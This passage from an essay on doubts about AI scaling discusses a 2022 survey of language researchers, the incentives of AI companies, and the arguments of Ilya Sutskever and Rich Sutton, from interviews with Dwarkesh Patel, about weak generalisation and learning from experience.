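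Expert agreement is most informative when the experts have tested their judgement on similar questions. By 2022, few people had tested theirs on scaling, and those who had often did badly, as the forecasts for the MATH benchmark showed. Most respondents also worked at universities, which could not afford to train models as large as GPT-3, so they had a reason to hope that progress depended on more than scale.

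The companies had the opposite incentive. Fortune contrasted the academics' doubts with the predictions of Altman, who wrote in February 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Amodei, who thought it could arrive as early as 2026. It noted that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and energy. These incentives are a reason to examine each side's arguments, but they do not show which side was wrong.

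Some of the 2022 answers can eventually be checked. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues because they thought the most-cited systems of 2022 would fail that test. Thirty percent of respondents expected funding and jobs in language research to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years.

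### Sutskever on generalisation

Two of the most discussed doubts of 2025 came from people whose earlier work had encouraged scaling. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, that he doubted another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research "just with big computers".

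Part of his argument was that the supply of text is finite, but his main concern was that models generalise much worse than people. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduced a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, it brought back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' high scores on difficult tests.

To explain it, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and does very well. Patel agreed with him that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought the models were a more extreme version of the first student, and he suspected that companies made this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the tests they wanted to do well on.

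Sutskever accepted that people learn vision and movement quickly largely because evolution prepared them to, but he thought this could not explain how they learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have had an effect. He took people's skill at learning these subjects as a sign that a better general method of learning exists. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and expected current methods to keep improving but eventually "peter out".

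Sutskever was therefore disputing the claim that abilities follow from more of the same training, including more of the reinforcement learning that companies were already doing. He did not dispute the scaling laws for loss, and he told Patel there was "nothing deep learning can't do". He expected further progress, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute him. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games fits his view less well, though the model had far more training than any human player. He also had a stake in the argument, because his company had raised $3 billion to look for a different approach.

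### Sutton on learning from experience

Rich Sutton raised a more fundamental objection when he spoke to Patel that September. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system needs to learn what will happen when it acts. He thought that understanding how a squirrel learns would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, with language only a thin layer on top.

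Patel suggested as a compromise that imitating text gives a model a reasonable starting point, which reinforcement learning then improves. Developers train reasoning models in roughly this way. Sutton rejected the compromise too, saying that without a goal there is no standard for a right action, so there is nothing for prior knowledge to be about. He added that researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

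The first part of this reply is unconvincing, because imitation gives models useful habits that reinforcement learning can build on. Sutton had a better answer when Patel cited the models' gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. He said that mathematics means working out the consequences of assumptions, while facts about the physical world have to be learned from experience. The proofs of 2026 therefore do little to settle his disagreement with supporters of language models.

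Sutton also argued that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients want and how a particular company works. Current models can keep such details in notes, as GPT-6 Astra did with the rules of new games, but Sutton wants the network itself to keep changing as it learns.

Like Sutskever, Sutton disputes the claim that more of the same training will be enough, but he also denies that text prediction is the right foundation. He still holds to the bitter lesson, and told Patel that search and learning had "totally won" against systems built on human knowledge. He therefore disagrees with the AAAI respondents who wanted at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. In Patel's summary, Sutton considers language models a "dead end", but Sutton gave them more credit in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's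 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.
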